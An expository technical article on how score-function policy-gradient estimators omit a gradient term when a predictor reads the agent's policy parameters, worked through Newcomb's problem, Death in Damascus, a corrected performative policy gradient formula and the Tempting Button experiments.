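# Score-function gradient estimators and predictors that read policy parameters

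## Newcomb's problem as a learning task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, store the agent's behaviour as a list of numbers. After each batch of experience, they adjust these numbers in the direction that appears to raise the average reward. When something in the agent's surroundings predicts its behaviour by inspecting the numbers, an agent that follows its reward signal can end up with half the available reward. The simplest example is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that philosophers have argued over since Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

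### The two boxes

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the problem as a conflict between two standard principles of choice. Under the principle of dominance, the agent should take both boxes, because the money is already in place and two boxes contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever it holds. Under the principle of expected utility, with probabilities conditional on the act, the agent should take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000,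 and by this calculation one-boxing is better whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it brings about, recommends two-boxing, while evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it is evidence for, recommends one-boxing.

Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that in the 2020 survey of the profession, 39% of the 1,071 respondents who took a position on the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one, while most of the rest gave some other answer. One-boxers argue that they end up richer. Two-boxers reply that being rewarded for an irrational choice does not make it rational.

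One proposal for reconciling the camps is that a causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake when the time comes to choose. Training a program is a way of cultivating a disposition, so even a convinced two-boxer may have reason to want a program that one-boxes, provided the predictor examines it after training. Whether a given learning algorithm will produce such a program is a separate, mathematical question.

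Sceptics have also doubted that anybody could face a predictor this good. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) answers them by analysing in detail how a predictor could reach significant accuracy with human participants. The doubt has much less force for software, since anyone with a copy of the program can run it.

### Policies, returns and gradient ascent

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a numerical reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. Most tasks have too many states to list these probabilities in a table, so engineers compute them from policy parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Newcomb's problem has only two actions, one-boxing and two-boxing, so a single parameter is enough.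 Let the probability of one-boxing be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then θ = 0 gives an even chance of each action, θ = 2 gives about an 88% chance of one-boxing, and no finite θ makes either action certain.

An episode is one complete run of the task from a starting state to an end. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted by multiplying each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. In Newcomb's problem, an episode is a single choice and the return is the payout. The policy is random, and often the environment is too, so the same θ yields different returns in different episodes. The learner is supposed to maximize the expected return J(θ), which is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probabilities.

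The usual tool for this is gradient ascent. The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction the function rises fastest. The algorithm takes a small step in that direction, computes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example f(θ₁, θ₂) = 10 − θ₁² − 3θ₂². At the point (1, 1), f equals 6 and its gradient is (−2, −6). A step of 0.05 times the gradient leads to (0.9, 0.7), where f equals 7.72, and further steps approach the maximum of 10 at (0, 0).

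The agent has no formula for the expected return J(θ) because it does not know how the environment produces states and rewards. It can only act, record what happens and estimate the gradient from the record. Many small steps average out noise in the estimate, but more data will not help if the estimate points the wrong way on average.

### Newcomblike decision processes

Most reinforcement learning theory models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward, and nothing else about the agent matters. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as mathematically convenient but poorly suited to environments in which other actors anticipate what the agent will do. Newcomb's predictor is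 such an actor. It fills the opaque box according to how the agent is disposed to choose, so two agents who take the same action in the same state can find different amounts in it.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) extends the Markov decision process to environments that respond to the agent's policy. A Newcomblike decision process also has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a transition function T, a bounded reward function R and a discount factor γ, but T and R take the whole policy π as an additional input. The next state is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the current state s, the action a and π, and the reward may depend on s, a, the next state and π. Both functions are defined even for actions that π never takes, so one can always ask what the agent would have earned by deviating from π while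 the environment still responded to π.

The running example is the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, which has one state and two actions. The opaque box is full with probability p, where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing. The payoffs are small round numbers instead of the usual dollar amounts.

| Action | Box full (probability p) | Box empty (probability 1 − p) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
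| One-box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Two-box | 15 | 5 | 5 + 10p |

At any given p, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. The policy as a whole, though, has expected return

J = p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which grows with p. An agent that always two-boxes earns 5 and an agent that always one-boxes earns 10. This is the "half" of the opening puzzle, and the fraction comes from these particular payoffs: with Nozick's dollar amounts the two-boxer would get a thousandth of what the one-boxer gets.

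Suppose p = 0.8. In the agent's records, episodes with one-boxing average 8, episodes with two-boxing average 13, and the mean over all episodes is 9. Two-boxing looks better, so the agent shifts to p = 0.6. The two averages fall to 6 and 11 and the overall mean falls to 8, but two-boxing still looks better by 5. Comparing actions at a fixed policy cannot show that the shift caused the loss.

In this model, the contents of the box and the agent's action are independent draws given p, so the predictor can mispredict the action even when it has the exact value of p. Its forecast matches the action half the time at p = 0.5 and every time at p = 0 or p = 1.

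Every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that does not randomise, but some Newcomblike decision processes, in which the environment can depend on the policy, have no such policy. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with Death in Damascus, an older problem from decision theory. Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and will wait there. The agent gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. If Death predicts each city with the probability that the agent's policy gives it, choosing either city with certainty earns 0, while tossing a fair coin earns 5 on average, the most any policy can achieve.

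Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given that the policy is being followed. They left policy-gradient methods for later work. These methods deserve a separate analysis because in theory they follow the gradient of J(θ) itself, and in the running example J increases all the way to one-boxing.

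### Where such environments occur

Bell and colleagues' longest example is a self-driving car. In a trial, the car might choose at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively, without other drivers being able to tell which it chose. The trial would probably favour careful driving, since the fall in accidents would outweigh the longer journeys. But if the manufacturer then put thousands of these cars on the road, all driving carefully, other drivers would learn that the cars rarely take risks, so they would cut in front of them and deny them right of way. Journeys would become much longer than the trial suggested, and some of the safety benefit would disappear too. The trial did not measure the effect of a reputation for careful driving, which the manufacturer needed to know. In Newcomb's problem, careful driving corresponds to two-boxing, and considerate treatment by other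 drivers corresponds to the full box.

Their second example is a recommendation system. Many users have a rough idea of how such a system works and avoid watching a cat video because they expect it to recommend many similar ones afterward. The success of a recommendation therefore depends on both the item shown and what the user believes about the system's policy.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das et al., 2026) describes a bank that uses an algorithm to approve loans. Applicants' credit scores are scattered around a population mean μ, and the algorithm approves or refuses applicants according to a threshold parameter θ. The bank gains when a borrower repays and loses when one defaults. Approvals also affect people's capital, and through it their future scores. In the model, the next mean is (1 − β)μ + β·f(approval rate), where f is a bounded function and β, between 0 and 1, sets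 how strongly the population responds. The best θ for the current population differs from the best θ once its own effect on the population is taken into account. In simulations with β = 0.5, the two policies earned different average utility.

These cases do not all fit the definition equally well. Other drivers respond before the car acts, based on what they expect it to do, much as Newcomb's predictor does. The borrowers respond over time to the approval rate, which in a large population is almost the same as responding to the loans the bank actually grants. A bank that tracked the mean score as part of the state would therefore face something close to an ordinary Markov decision process. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying timid automated cars. They also believe, but have not measured, that Newcomblike dynamics are commonplace wherever AI systems deal with other agents.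 They expect most real settings to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of what surrounds a car reacts just to its movements.

Research on forecasts that alter the data they are meant to forecast led to nearly the same model. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) defines a Markov decision process whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy in use. Both papers cite recommender systems and autonomous vehicles. In both models, the environment may respond to the policy in ways that no rational opponent would. Game theory usually assumes that the other players choose their best reply, but Bell and colleagues doubt that this describes people who share a road with automated cars.

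### What the predictor reads

The definition of a Newcomblike decision process does not specify how information about the policy reaches the environment. If the policy is a program, this can happen in several ways, because software that "randomises" normally uses a number generator whose entire output is determined by a starting value, the seed.

A parameter-reading predictor bases its forecast on θ, or on the action probabilities that θ determines, and not on the action the agent draws. An action-reading predictor makes a forecast that depends on the action drawn, with an accuracy that does not depend on θ. A seed-sharing predictor runs the policy with the same random numbers that the agent will use.

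The running example uses a parameter-reading predictor. Philosophers more often have an action-reading one in mind, but Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code can predict the distribution it draws from. The predictor can fill the box with probability exactly p without calculating p, by running a copy of the agent once with fresh random numbers and filling the box if the copy one-boxes.

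The predictor may also read the policy imperfectly. In the version that Aryal and colleagues simulated, a predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α), which equals p when α = 1 and 0.5 when α = 0.5. Their boxes hold 1 and 10, and one-boxing is the best policy once α exceeds 0.55. With 5 in the transparent box, as in the running example, the threshold would be 0.75.

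## The score-function estimator and the term it omits

The most direct way to estimate the gradient of J(θ) is to change one parameter slightly, play many episodes, measure the change in average return, and repeat for every other parameter. This works in any environment, even one that contains a predictor, but a neural network with a million weights would need a million such experiments for each gradient step. The score-function estimator gets the whole gradient from episodes played at a single setting of θ, but it assumes that the parameters affect the return only through the agent's actions. A predictor that reads the parameters makes this assumption false, so the estimate omits part of the gradient.

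### The log-derivative identity

Suppose that a random outcome x has probability P_θ(x) and payoff r(x). The average payoff is Σ r(x) P_θ(x), summed over all outcomes, and its gradient is Σ r(x) ∇P_θ(x). Sampling cannot estimate this second sum directly, because the gradients ∇P_θ(x) are not probabilities. Some are negative, and together they add up to zero. A rule of calculus gets round the difficulty. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P / P, so ∇P = P ∇log P, and therefore

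∇ Σ r(x) P_θ(x) = Σ P_θ(x) r(x) ∇log P_θ(x) = E[ r(x) ∇log P_θ(x) ],

where E stands for the average over outcomes that occur with probabilities P_θ(x). To estimate it, one draws outcomes, multiplies each payoff by the score ∇log P_θ(x), and takes the mean.

If two actions always pay 3 and 1, and the probability of the better one is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as in the one-parameter policy for Newcomb's problem, the score is 1 − p for the better action and −p for the worse one. At θ = 0, the payoff times the score is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the better action and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 for the worse one. The two actions are equally likely, so the average is 0.5. Differentiating the expected payoff directly gives the same result. The expected payoff is 1 + 2p, and p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) = 0.25 per unit of θ, so the expected payoff rises at 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

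The scores average zero in this example, as they do in general, because probabilities sum to 1 for every θ and so their gradients sum to 0. Several later steps use this fact.

Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, trace the method, which statisticians also call the likelihood-ratio method, to late-1960s work on simulation with independent draws from one distribution. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) survey it in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* as one of three strategies, along with pathwise and measure-valued estimators. Baxter and Bartlett add in one sentence that if the payoff itself depends on θ, the formula must also include the average of ∇r(θ, x). This is the omitted term in its simplest form, so the mathematics of the problem is as old as the method. Reinforcement learning normally leaves the term out because the payoff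 in ordinary environments does not itself depend on θ.

### From one draw to a whole episode

In the 1980s, researchers in simulation extended the method to Markov processes. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, independently developed a version for learning agents and named it REINFORCE.

The random outcome is now a whole trajectory τ, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on of states and actions in an episode. In a Markov decision process, its probability is a product. Let μ(s₀) be the probability of starting in state s₀, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Then

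P_θ(τ) = μ(s₀) · π_θ(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π_θ(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P_θ(τ) = log μ(s₀) + Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Only the policy's probabilities contain θ. The gradients of log μ and log T are zero, so the score of the trajectory is just the sum of the scores of its actions. With G for the return of the episode, the identity gives

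∇J(θ) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Recent teaching texts give the same reason for the cancellation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies the formula to training language models, prints "= 0" beneath the start-state and transition terms because neither depends on θ. In the lecture *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*, Jamieson says the dynamics and start distribution "vanish" for this reason.

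The cancellation is valuable because the program can compute the remaining score, ∇log π_θ, from its own network and can observe the return. It needs no model of the environment, meaning no formula or learned approximation for μ, T or the rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the "magic" of the result, since the agent can treat the world as an unknown source of samples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that it is hard to determine how the system would evolve under a different policy, but estimating how strongly the score correlates with the value of the action takes only sample averages.

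The estimator still accounts for the consequences of actions. If an action leads to a better state ten steps later, the return of that episode is higher, and the action's score gets more weight. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) give a version of the theorem that allows a learned estimate of action values to replace the return. They stress that the gradient contains no separate term for the policy's effect on which states come up. A Markov decision process does not require one, because the policy influences later states only through actions, and the values of those actions already include that influence.

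Williams states the assumption explicitly in his proof. He considers a network of units with random outputs and argues that once a unit's output is specified, its weights have "no influence on the ultimate value of r", where r is the reward. From this he derives that the average update points along the gradient of expected reward, provided all weights share one learning rate. Baxter and Bartlett make the equivalent assumption when they describe the distribution of the next state as "a fixed function of the control", where the control is the action.

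Williams also assumes that the environment's responses follow a stationary distribution, one that stays the same over time, so that the expected reward is a definite function of the weights. Newcomb's predictor can satisfy this assumption. If θ stays fixed, the predictor fills the box with the same probability in every episode, so J(θ) is still a well-defined objective. The proof fails later, where Williams differentiates the expected reward for each output and takes the result to be zero.

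### When the environment depends on the parameters

Now let the start state, the transitions and the rewards all depend on θ, and write them μ_θ, T_θ and R_θ. This covers every Newcomblike decision process whose responses vary smoothly with the policy, and adds the possibility of a start state that depends on the policy. The expected return is the sum of P_θ(τ) G_θ(τ) over all trajectories, and both factors now contain θ in new places. By the product rule,

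∇J(θ) = E[ G_θ ∇log P_θ(τ) ] + E[ ∇G_θ ].

The score ∇log P_θ(τ) no longer reduces to the scores of the actions, because μ_θ and T_θ also contribute. The full gradient has four parts.

| Part | Formula | Route by which θ affects the return |
|---|---|---|
| Policy term | E[ G_θ · Σₜ ∇log π_θ ] | The agent's own choices |
| Start-state term | E[ G_θ · ∇log μ_θ ] | Preparations made before the agent's first move |
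| Transition term | E[ G_θ · Σₜ ∇log T_θ ] | Reactions that change what an action leads to |
| Reward term | E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇R_θ ] | Changes in the pay for the same events |

The policy term is the mean of the score-function estimator, and the other three parts add up to the omitted term. If drivers cut in front of a car more often when they know its software is cautious, the car's parameters affect its journey, and this effect is part of the transition term. If an insurer inspected the software and set the premium accordingly, the parameters would affect the car's costs, and that effect would be part of the reward term.

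How the omitted term divides among its parts depends partly on how we choose to describe the problem. If we treat the contents of Newcomb's opaque box as a hidden feature of the start state, the predictor's influence appears in the start-state term. If we instead leave the contents out of the state and let the average reward for each action depend on p, the same influence appears in the reward term, and the total is unchanged.

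Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, include the policy twice in the formula for expected return, once as the policy that chooses the actions and once as the policy to which the environment responds. We can write this as J(θ, θ′), where θ determines the choice of actions and θ′ determines the environment's response. In real episodes θ′ always equals θ, and the full gradient counts the effect of changing both together. The score-function estimator measures the effect of changing θ with θ′ held fixed, so it omits the effect of changing θ′.

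These formulas require J to change smoothly with θ. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor filled the box only when p exceeded 0.5. A small change in θ would then affect the box only at the threshold, so the omitted term would be zero everywhere else. At p = 0.4, even the full gradient would lead the agent towards two-boxing, because it would not reflect the jump in J at p = 0.5. Chen and Huang exclude such cases by assuming that the transitions and rewards vary smoothly with the policy.

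### A single decision

For a problem with one decision, such as Newcomb's, the formulas become much shorter. Let q(a; θ) be the expected return given that the agent takes action a, in an environment that responds to θ. The expected return of the policy is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) q(a; θ),

with the sum over actions. The product rule splits its gradient in two:

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇π_θ(a) q(a; θ) + Σ π_θ(a) ∇q(a; θ).

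The score-function estimator averages the return times ∇log π_θ(a). Action a comes up with probability π_θ(a) and then brings q(a; θ) on average, so the mean of the estimator is Σ π_θ(a) q(a; θ) ∇log π_θ(a), which equals Σ ∇π_θ(a) q(a; θ). The omitted term is

Σ π_θ(a) ∇q(a; θ).

The omitted term is the rate at which the environment changes each action's value as θ changes, averaged over the actions the policy takes.

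The estimator is unbiased exactly when this sum is zero. The sum is zero if the expected return from each action does not vary with θ, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. It can also be zero when these returns vary, because the changes can cancel. For example, many algorithms add a bonus of −λ log π_θ(a) to the reward, with λ a positive constant, to keep the policy from settling on one action too early. The reward for each action then depends explicitly on θ, but the bonus contributes −λ Σ π_θ(a) ∇log π_θ(a) to the omitted term. This contribution is zero because the expected score is zero, so the estimator remains unbiased.

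In Death in Damascus, where avoiding Death earns 10, the omitted term does not generally cancel. The agent and Death each independently pick Damascus with probability p and Aleppo otherwise. Going to Damascus earns an average of 10(1 − p), and going to Aleppo earns an average of 10p. At p = 0.8 these are 2 and 8, and p rises at a rate of 0.16 per unit of θ. The mean of the estimator is therefore 0.16 × (2 − 8) = −0.96. Raising θ also lowers the value of Damascus at a rate of 1.6 per unit and raises the value of Aleppo at the same rate, so the omitted term is 0.8 × (−1.6) + 0.2 × 1.6 = −0.96. The full gradient is the sum of the two, −1.92.

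Here the estimator gives exactly half the gradient, and the omitted term is the other half. The estimator correctly moves the agent away from Damascus, but at half the speed. At p = 0.5 both halves are zero, as they should be. The halves are equal because the payoff depends only on whether the agent and Death pick the same city, so shifting one party's probability has the same effect as shifting the other's. Newcomb's payoffs lack this symmetry, and there the estimator and the omitted term have opposite signs.

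### Shared randomness

The condition concerns the expected return *given the action*, which can vary with θ even if nothing in the environment reads θ. Suppose the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and takes action A if u is below p and action B otherwise, and the environment has access to u and pays 10u for A and nothing for B. The payoff is fixed for any given u and action, but when the agent takes A, u lies between 0 and p, so the average payoff for A is 5p, which rises with p.

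The expected return is p × 5p = 5p², so its derivative with respect to p is 10p. The estimator gives 5p on average, the difference in average payoff between A and B, so it again misses half the gradient. The ordinary derivation implicitly rules this situation out by writing the probability of a trajectory as a product in which T depends only on the state and the action. That step assumes that the environment's random draws are independent of the draws the policy uses to select actions. If they share a source of randomness, the action carries information about u, and the amount depends on θ.

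Conversely, the estimator can be unbiased even when the environment is closely tied to the agent's action. If a predictor forecasts the sampled action correctly 99% of the time whatever θ is, then q(a; θ) is constant in θ for each action, and the omitted term is zero.

### Why more episodes do not help

Practitioners are used to bad gradient estimates. Jamieson describes the variance of the basic estimator as "typically huge", because the estimator relies on the random return of a whole trajectory. The usual remedy is more data, since the typical error of an average over independent episodes is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes.

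In Death in Damascus at p = 0.8, a single episode gives an estimate of 2, −8 or 0, with probabilities of 16%, 16% and 68%. The mean is −0.96 and the standard deviation is about 3.2. Averaging 100 episodes reduces the standard deviation to 0.32, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.032. With 10,000 episodes, the average is reliably close to −0.96, which is about 30 standard deviations from the full gradient of −1.92. Baxter and Bartlett cite the law of large numbers as the guarantee that the method works, but it ensures only that the average approaches the estimator's mean.

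A biased estimate can still be useful. Baxter and Bartlett's own algorithm is biased by design because it gives actions less weight the further back they lie, which lowers the variance. They require at least that the average estimate lie within 90 degrees of the true gradient, so that a small step along it still improves the objective. With a single parameter, the average estimate only needs the right sign. Their algorithm also has a setting that can make the bias arbitrarily small, but this increases the variance. The score-function estimator has no such setting for the omitted term, because every episode comes from an environment that is responding to the current θ, and the scores of the actions do not include how that response would change with θ.

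### The performative policy gradient theorem

A general formula for problems with many steps appeared only recently. Basu and colleagues, whose loan example illustrated how a policy can alter its own environment, posted their performative policy gradient theorem in December 2025, and their paper is on the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It extends the classical theorem to environments whose transitions and rewards depend on the policy, with the start distribution fixed. In the notation used here, the published formula is

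∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ { A(sₜ, aₜ) · ( ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇log T_θ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ) + ∇R_θ(sₜ, aₜ) } ].

The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, minus the expected return from s when the policy chooses the action. The formula correctly includes a classical term, a transition term and a reward term, but the weight on the transition term is wrong. Given the state and action, A(sₜ, aₜ) is a fixed number, while the score ∇log T_θ averages to zero over the possible next states. The transition term as printed therefore has a mean of zero and adds nothing to the gradient.

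A small example shows the error. An agent chooses between two actions that have identical effects, and p is the policy's probability of choosing the first. Whichever action the agent takes, the environment moves it with probability p to a good state, where it receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends. Otherwise it moves to a bad state that gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is 9p, so the gradient is 9∇p. But the printed formula gives a gradient of zero, because neither action has an advantage over the other, which makes A zero throughout, and the rewards in the two states do not depend on θ.

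The mistake is in the last step of the proof. In the line before, Basu and colleagues correctly multiply ∇log T_θ by the return of the whole episode. They then replace the return with the advantage, as in the classical theorem. This is valid for the term containing the policy's score, where only the action's average value over everything that may follow matters. But the transition term depends on how good one next state is compared with another, which the advantage averages out.

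Chen and Huang provide the correct weight. They calculate how the expected return responds to a change in the probability of a single transition from s to s′ under action a. Without the entropy bonus they use elsewhere, the answer is proportional to R(s, a) + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the expected return from the next state onward. The reward R(s, a) is the same for every next state and so averages out. This leaves

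∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ { A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) ∇log T_θ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + ∇R_θ(sₜ, aₜ) } ].

In the two-state example, the transition term is now 0.9 × 10 × ∇p = 9∇p, which is the correct value. If the reward also depends on the next state, the weight must include both the reward and γV(sₜ₊₁). If the start state depends on θ, the gradient also includes the term E[ V(s₀) ∇log μ_θ(s₀) ].

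Another result in the paper by Basu and colleagues supports the correction. Their formula for the difference in expected return between two policies multiplies the change in transition probabilities by the value of the next state, and it gives the corrected gradient as the two policies approach each other. The error matters less for their algorithm than for the theorem, because the algorithm estimates the advantage from the observed return, which does depend on the next state.

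With the right weight, the formula shows why the environment's dependence on θ is a problem for the learner. The learner can compute ∇log π_θ from its own policy, but, as Chen and Huang point out, the gradients of the transition probabilities and rewards are unknown. Calculating them would require knowing how the predictor turns parameters into forecasts. Episodes at a single θ do not provide this information, because they record what the predictor did at that θ and not what it would have done at a neighbouring one.

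## A predictor that reads the policy parameters

In the running example, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the policy's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p. With p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), we can calculate the full gradient, the mean of the score-function estimator, and the omitted term at every θ from these averages.

### The gradient and its estimate

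The expected return is J = 5 + 5p, and p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of θ, so the full gradient is 5p(1 − p). This is positive for every θ, so a little more one-boxing always raises the expected return.

The score is 1 − p for one-boxing and −p for two-boxing. To get the mean of the estimator, we multiply each action's probability by its average payoff and its score, then add:

p · 10p · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) · (−p) = p(1 − p) · [10p − (5 + 10p)] = −5p(1 − p).

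The omitted term comes from the contents of the box. A rise in p increases the average payoff of both actions at a rate of 10, so the term is

p · 10p(1 − p) + (1 − p) · 10p(1 − p) = 10p(1 − p).

The two parts add up to 5p(1 − p), as they should. The estimator has the correct magnitude but the wrong sign at every θ, so a learner that follows it moves opposite to the true gradient.

If p′ is the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box, the expected return is 5 − 5p + 10p′. If the agent moves one percentage point of probability from one-boxing to two-boxing, it gains 0.05 from the transparent box but loses 0.10 because the opaque box is full less often, and the estimator measures only the gain.

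The exact reversal depends on these payoffs. With b in the transparent box and M in the opaque one, the estimator's mean is −b · p(1 − p) and the omitted term is M · p(1 − p). M does not appear in the estimator's mean, so doubling it would not make the learner more likely to one-box. With Nozick's dollar amounts, the true slope is 999 times as steep as the estimated one and has the opposite sign.

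An imperfect predictor changes the true slope but not the estimate. If the predictor has accuracy α, in Aryal and colleagues' sense, the expected return rises with p at a rate of 20α − 15, while the estimator still implies a rate of −5. At α = 0.5, the forecast does not depend on the policy and the estimator is exactly right. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the estimate has the right sign but overstates the benefit of two-boxing. Above 0.75, it has the wrong sign.

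In simulations by Aryal and colleagues, which use slightly different payoffs, the agent one-boxes whenever the predictor is accurate enough for one-boxing to have the higher expected return. But that agent starts with the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, while a score-function learner has only its record of actions and payouts. The simulated agent calculates the return of every policy on a grid, letting the predictor respond to each one, and picks the best.

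### Four rounds of learning

Suppose the learner starts at θ = 0 and adds the exact mean of the estimator to θ after each round, which is gradient ascent with a step size of 1. The first update is −5 × 0.25 = −1.25, which lowers p from 0.50 to 0.22. The table shows four rounds. The forecast column gives the return the new policy would have received if each action's reward had stayed the same as in the previous round.

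| Round | p | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing | Forecast return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 10.0 | – | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The first update lowers the return from 7.5 to 6.1. Two-boxing averaged 10 in round 1 and one-boxing averaged 5, so based on that data, a policy that two-boxes 78% of the time should earn 8.9. It earns less because the predictor now fills the box 22% of the time instead of 50%. In each later round, the forecast is again higher than the previous round's return, while the actual return is lower.

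An engineer who checked the gradient code against the data from any single round would find no error. The engineer would have to compare rounds to see that the return keeps falling, even though every update should have raised it.

A learner that followed the full gradient would change p by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Its p would rise from 0.50 to 0.78, 0.89 and then 0.93, and its return would rise from 7.5 to 8.9, 9.5 and then 9.7. In both cases the steps shrink because the factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as the policy becomes more certain.

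These figures come from a calculation and not from a training run. They use the estimator's exact mean, while a real learner has to work with samples. At p = 0.5, four kinds of episode are equally likely:

| Episode | Payout | Payout × score |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, opaque box full | 10 | 5 |
| One-box, opaque box empty | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box, opaque box full | 15 | −7.5 |
| Two-box, opaque box empty | 5 | −2.5 |

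The mean is −1.25, as before, and the standard deviation is about 4.5. A learner that updated after every episode would move towards one-boxing a quarter of the time. With batches of 100 episodes, the standard deviation falls to 0.45, and about three batches in a thousand would move the learner towards one-boxing.

The effect is much easier to see with these small payoffs than with Nozick's $1,000 and $1,000,000. With his amounts, the mean at p = 0.5 is −250 and the standard deviation is about 354,000, so the learner would need about two million episodes to reduce the typical error of the average to the size of the average. In a run of ordinary length, the policy would probably appear to change at random rather than move steadily toward two-boxing.

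### The tempting button

Researchers have run standard policy-gradient programs in a closely related environment. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, built environments that contain a simulation of the agent and respond to what it would do in situations it is not in. In one of them, Tempting Button, the agent is in a room with a button on a quarter of its turns, and it gets a reward of 1 for pushing the button and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns there is no button, and the agent's action makes no difference. The environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and gives a reward of −1 if it would push and 1 if it would not.

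If the agent pushes with probability q whenever it finds a button, its average reward per turn is

0.25 · (2q − 1) + 0.75 · (1 − 2q) = 0.5 − q.

Always pushing therefore earns an average reward of −0.5, and never pushing earns 0.5. But in turns with a button, pushing earns 2 more than refusing, and the learner can connect a push or a refusal with a reward only in those turns. For a policy that treats the two kinds of room separately, the score-function estimator implies that the average reward rises with q at a rate of 0.5, but it actually falls at a rate of 1.

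The results agree with this. Alexander and colleagues ran each program for 100,000 steps on each of five random seeds. A2C, a common actor-critic method, averaged −0.498 per turn, meaning it pushed the button almost every time. PPO, another widely used policy-gradient method, averaged −0.242, meaning it pushed about 74% of the time. PPO may have learned more slowly or settled on a less extreme policy, but an average over so many steps can't distinguish these. Two value-based programs did nearly as badly as A2C.

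Tempting Button is relevant here because the agent's disposition affects its reward by a route that its actions do not reveal. It is not Newcomb's problem, though, and both policy-gradient programs add other components to the basic estimator. Basu and colleagues also ran experiments in an environment that depends on the policy, but their main comparison was with methods designed to find stable policies, not with plain REINFORCE, so it does not isolate the effect of the omitted term.

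### A predictor that runs copies of the agent

The calculation assumes that the predictor knows the exact value of p. Bell and colleagues point out that a predictor with the agent's source code may not be able to extract the exact probabilities from it, but can always estimate them by sampling. If the predictor runs a single copy with fresh random numbers and fills the box when the copy one-boxes, the return function 5 + 5p and the bias stay the same, because the copy's action is independent of the agent's own given θ. The payout depends on the copy's action, which is also drawn from the policy, but the estimator multiplies the payout only by the score of the agent's own action. (Multiplying it by the copy's score as well would add the missing 10p(1 − p).) The random numbers have to be fresh because a copy that used the agent's own would always make the same choice as the agent.

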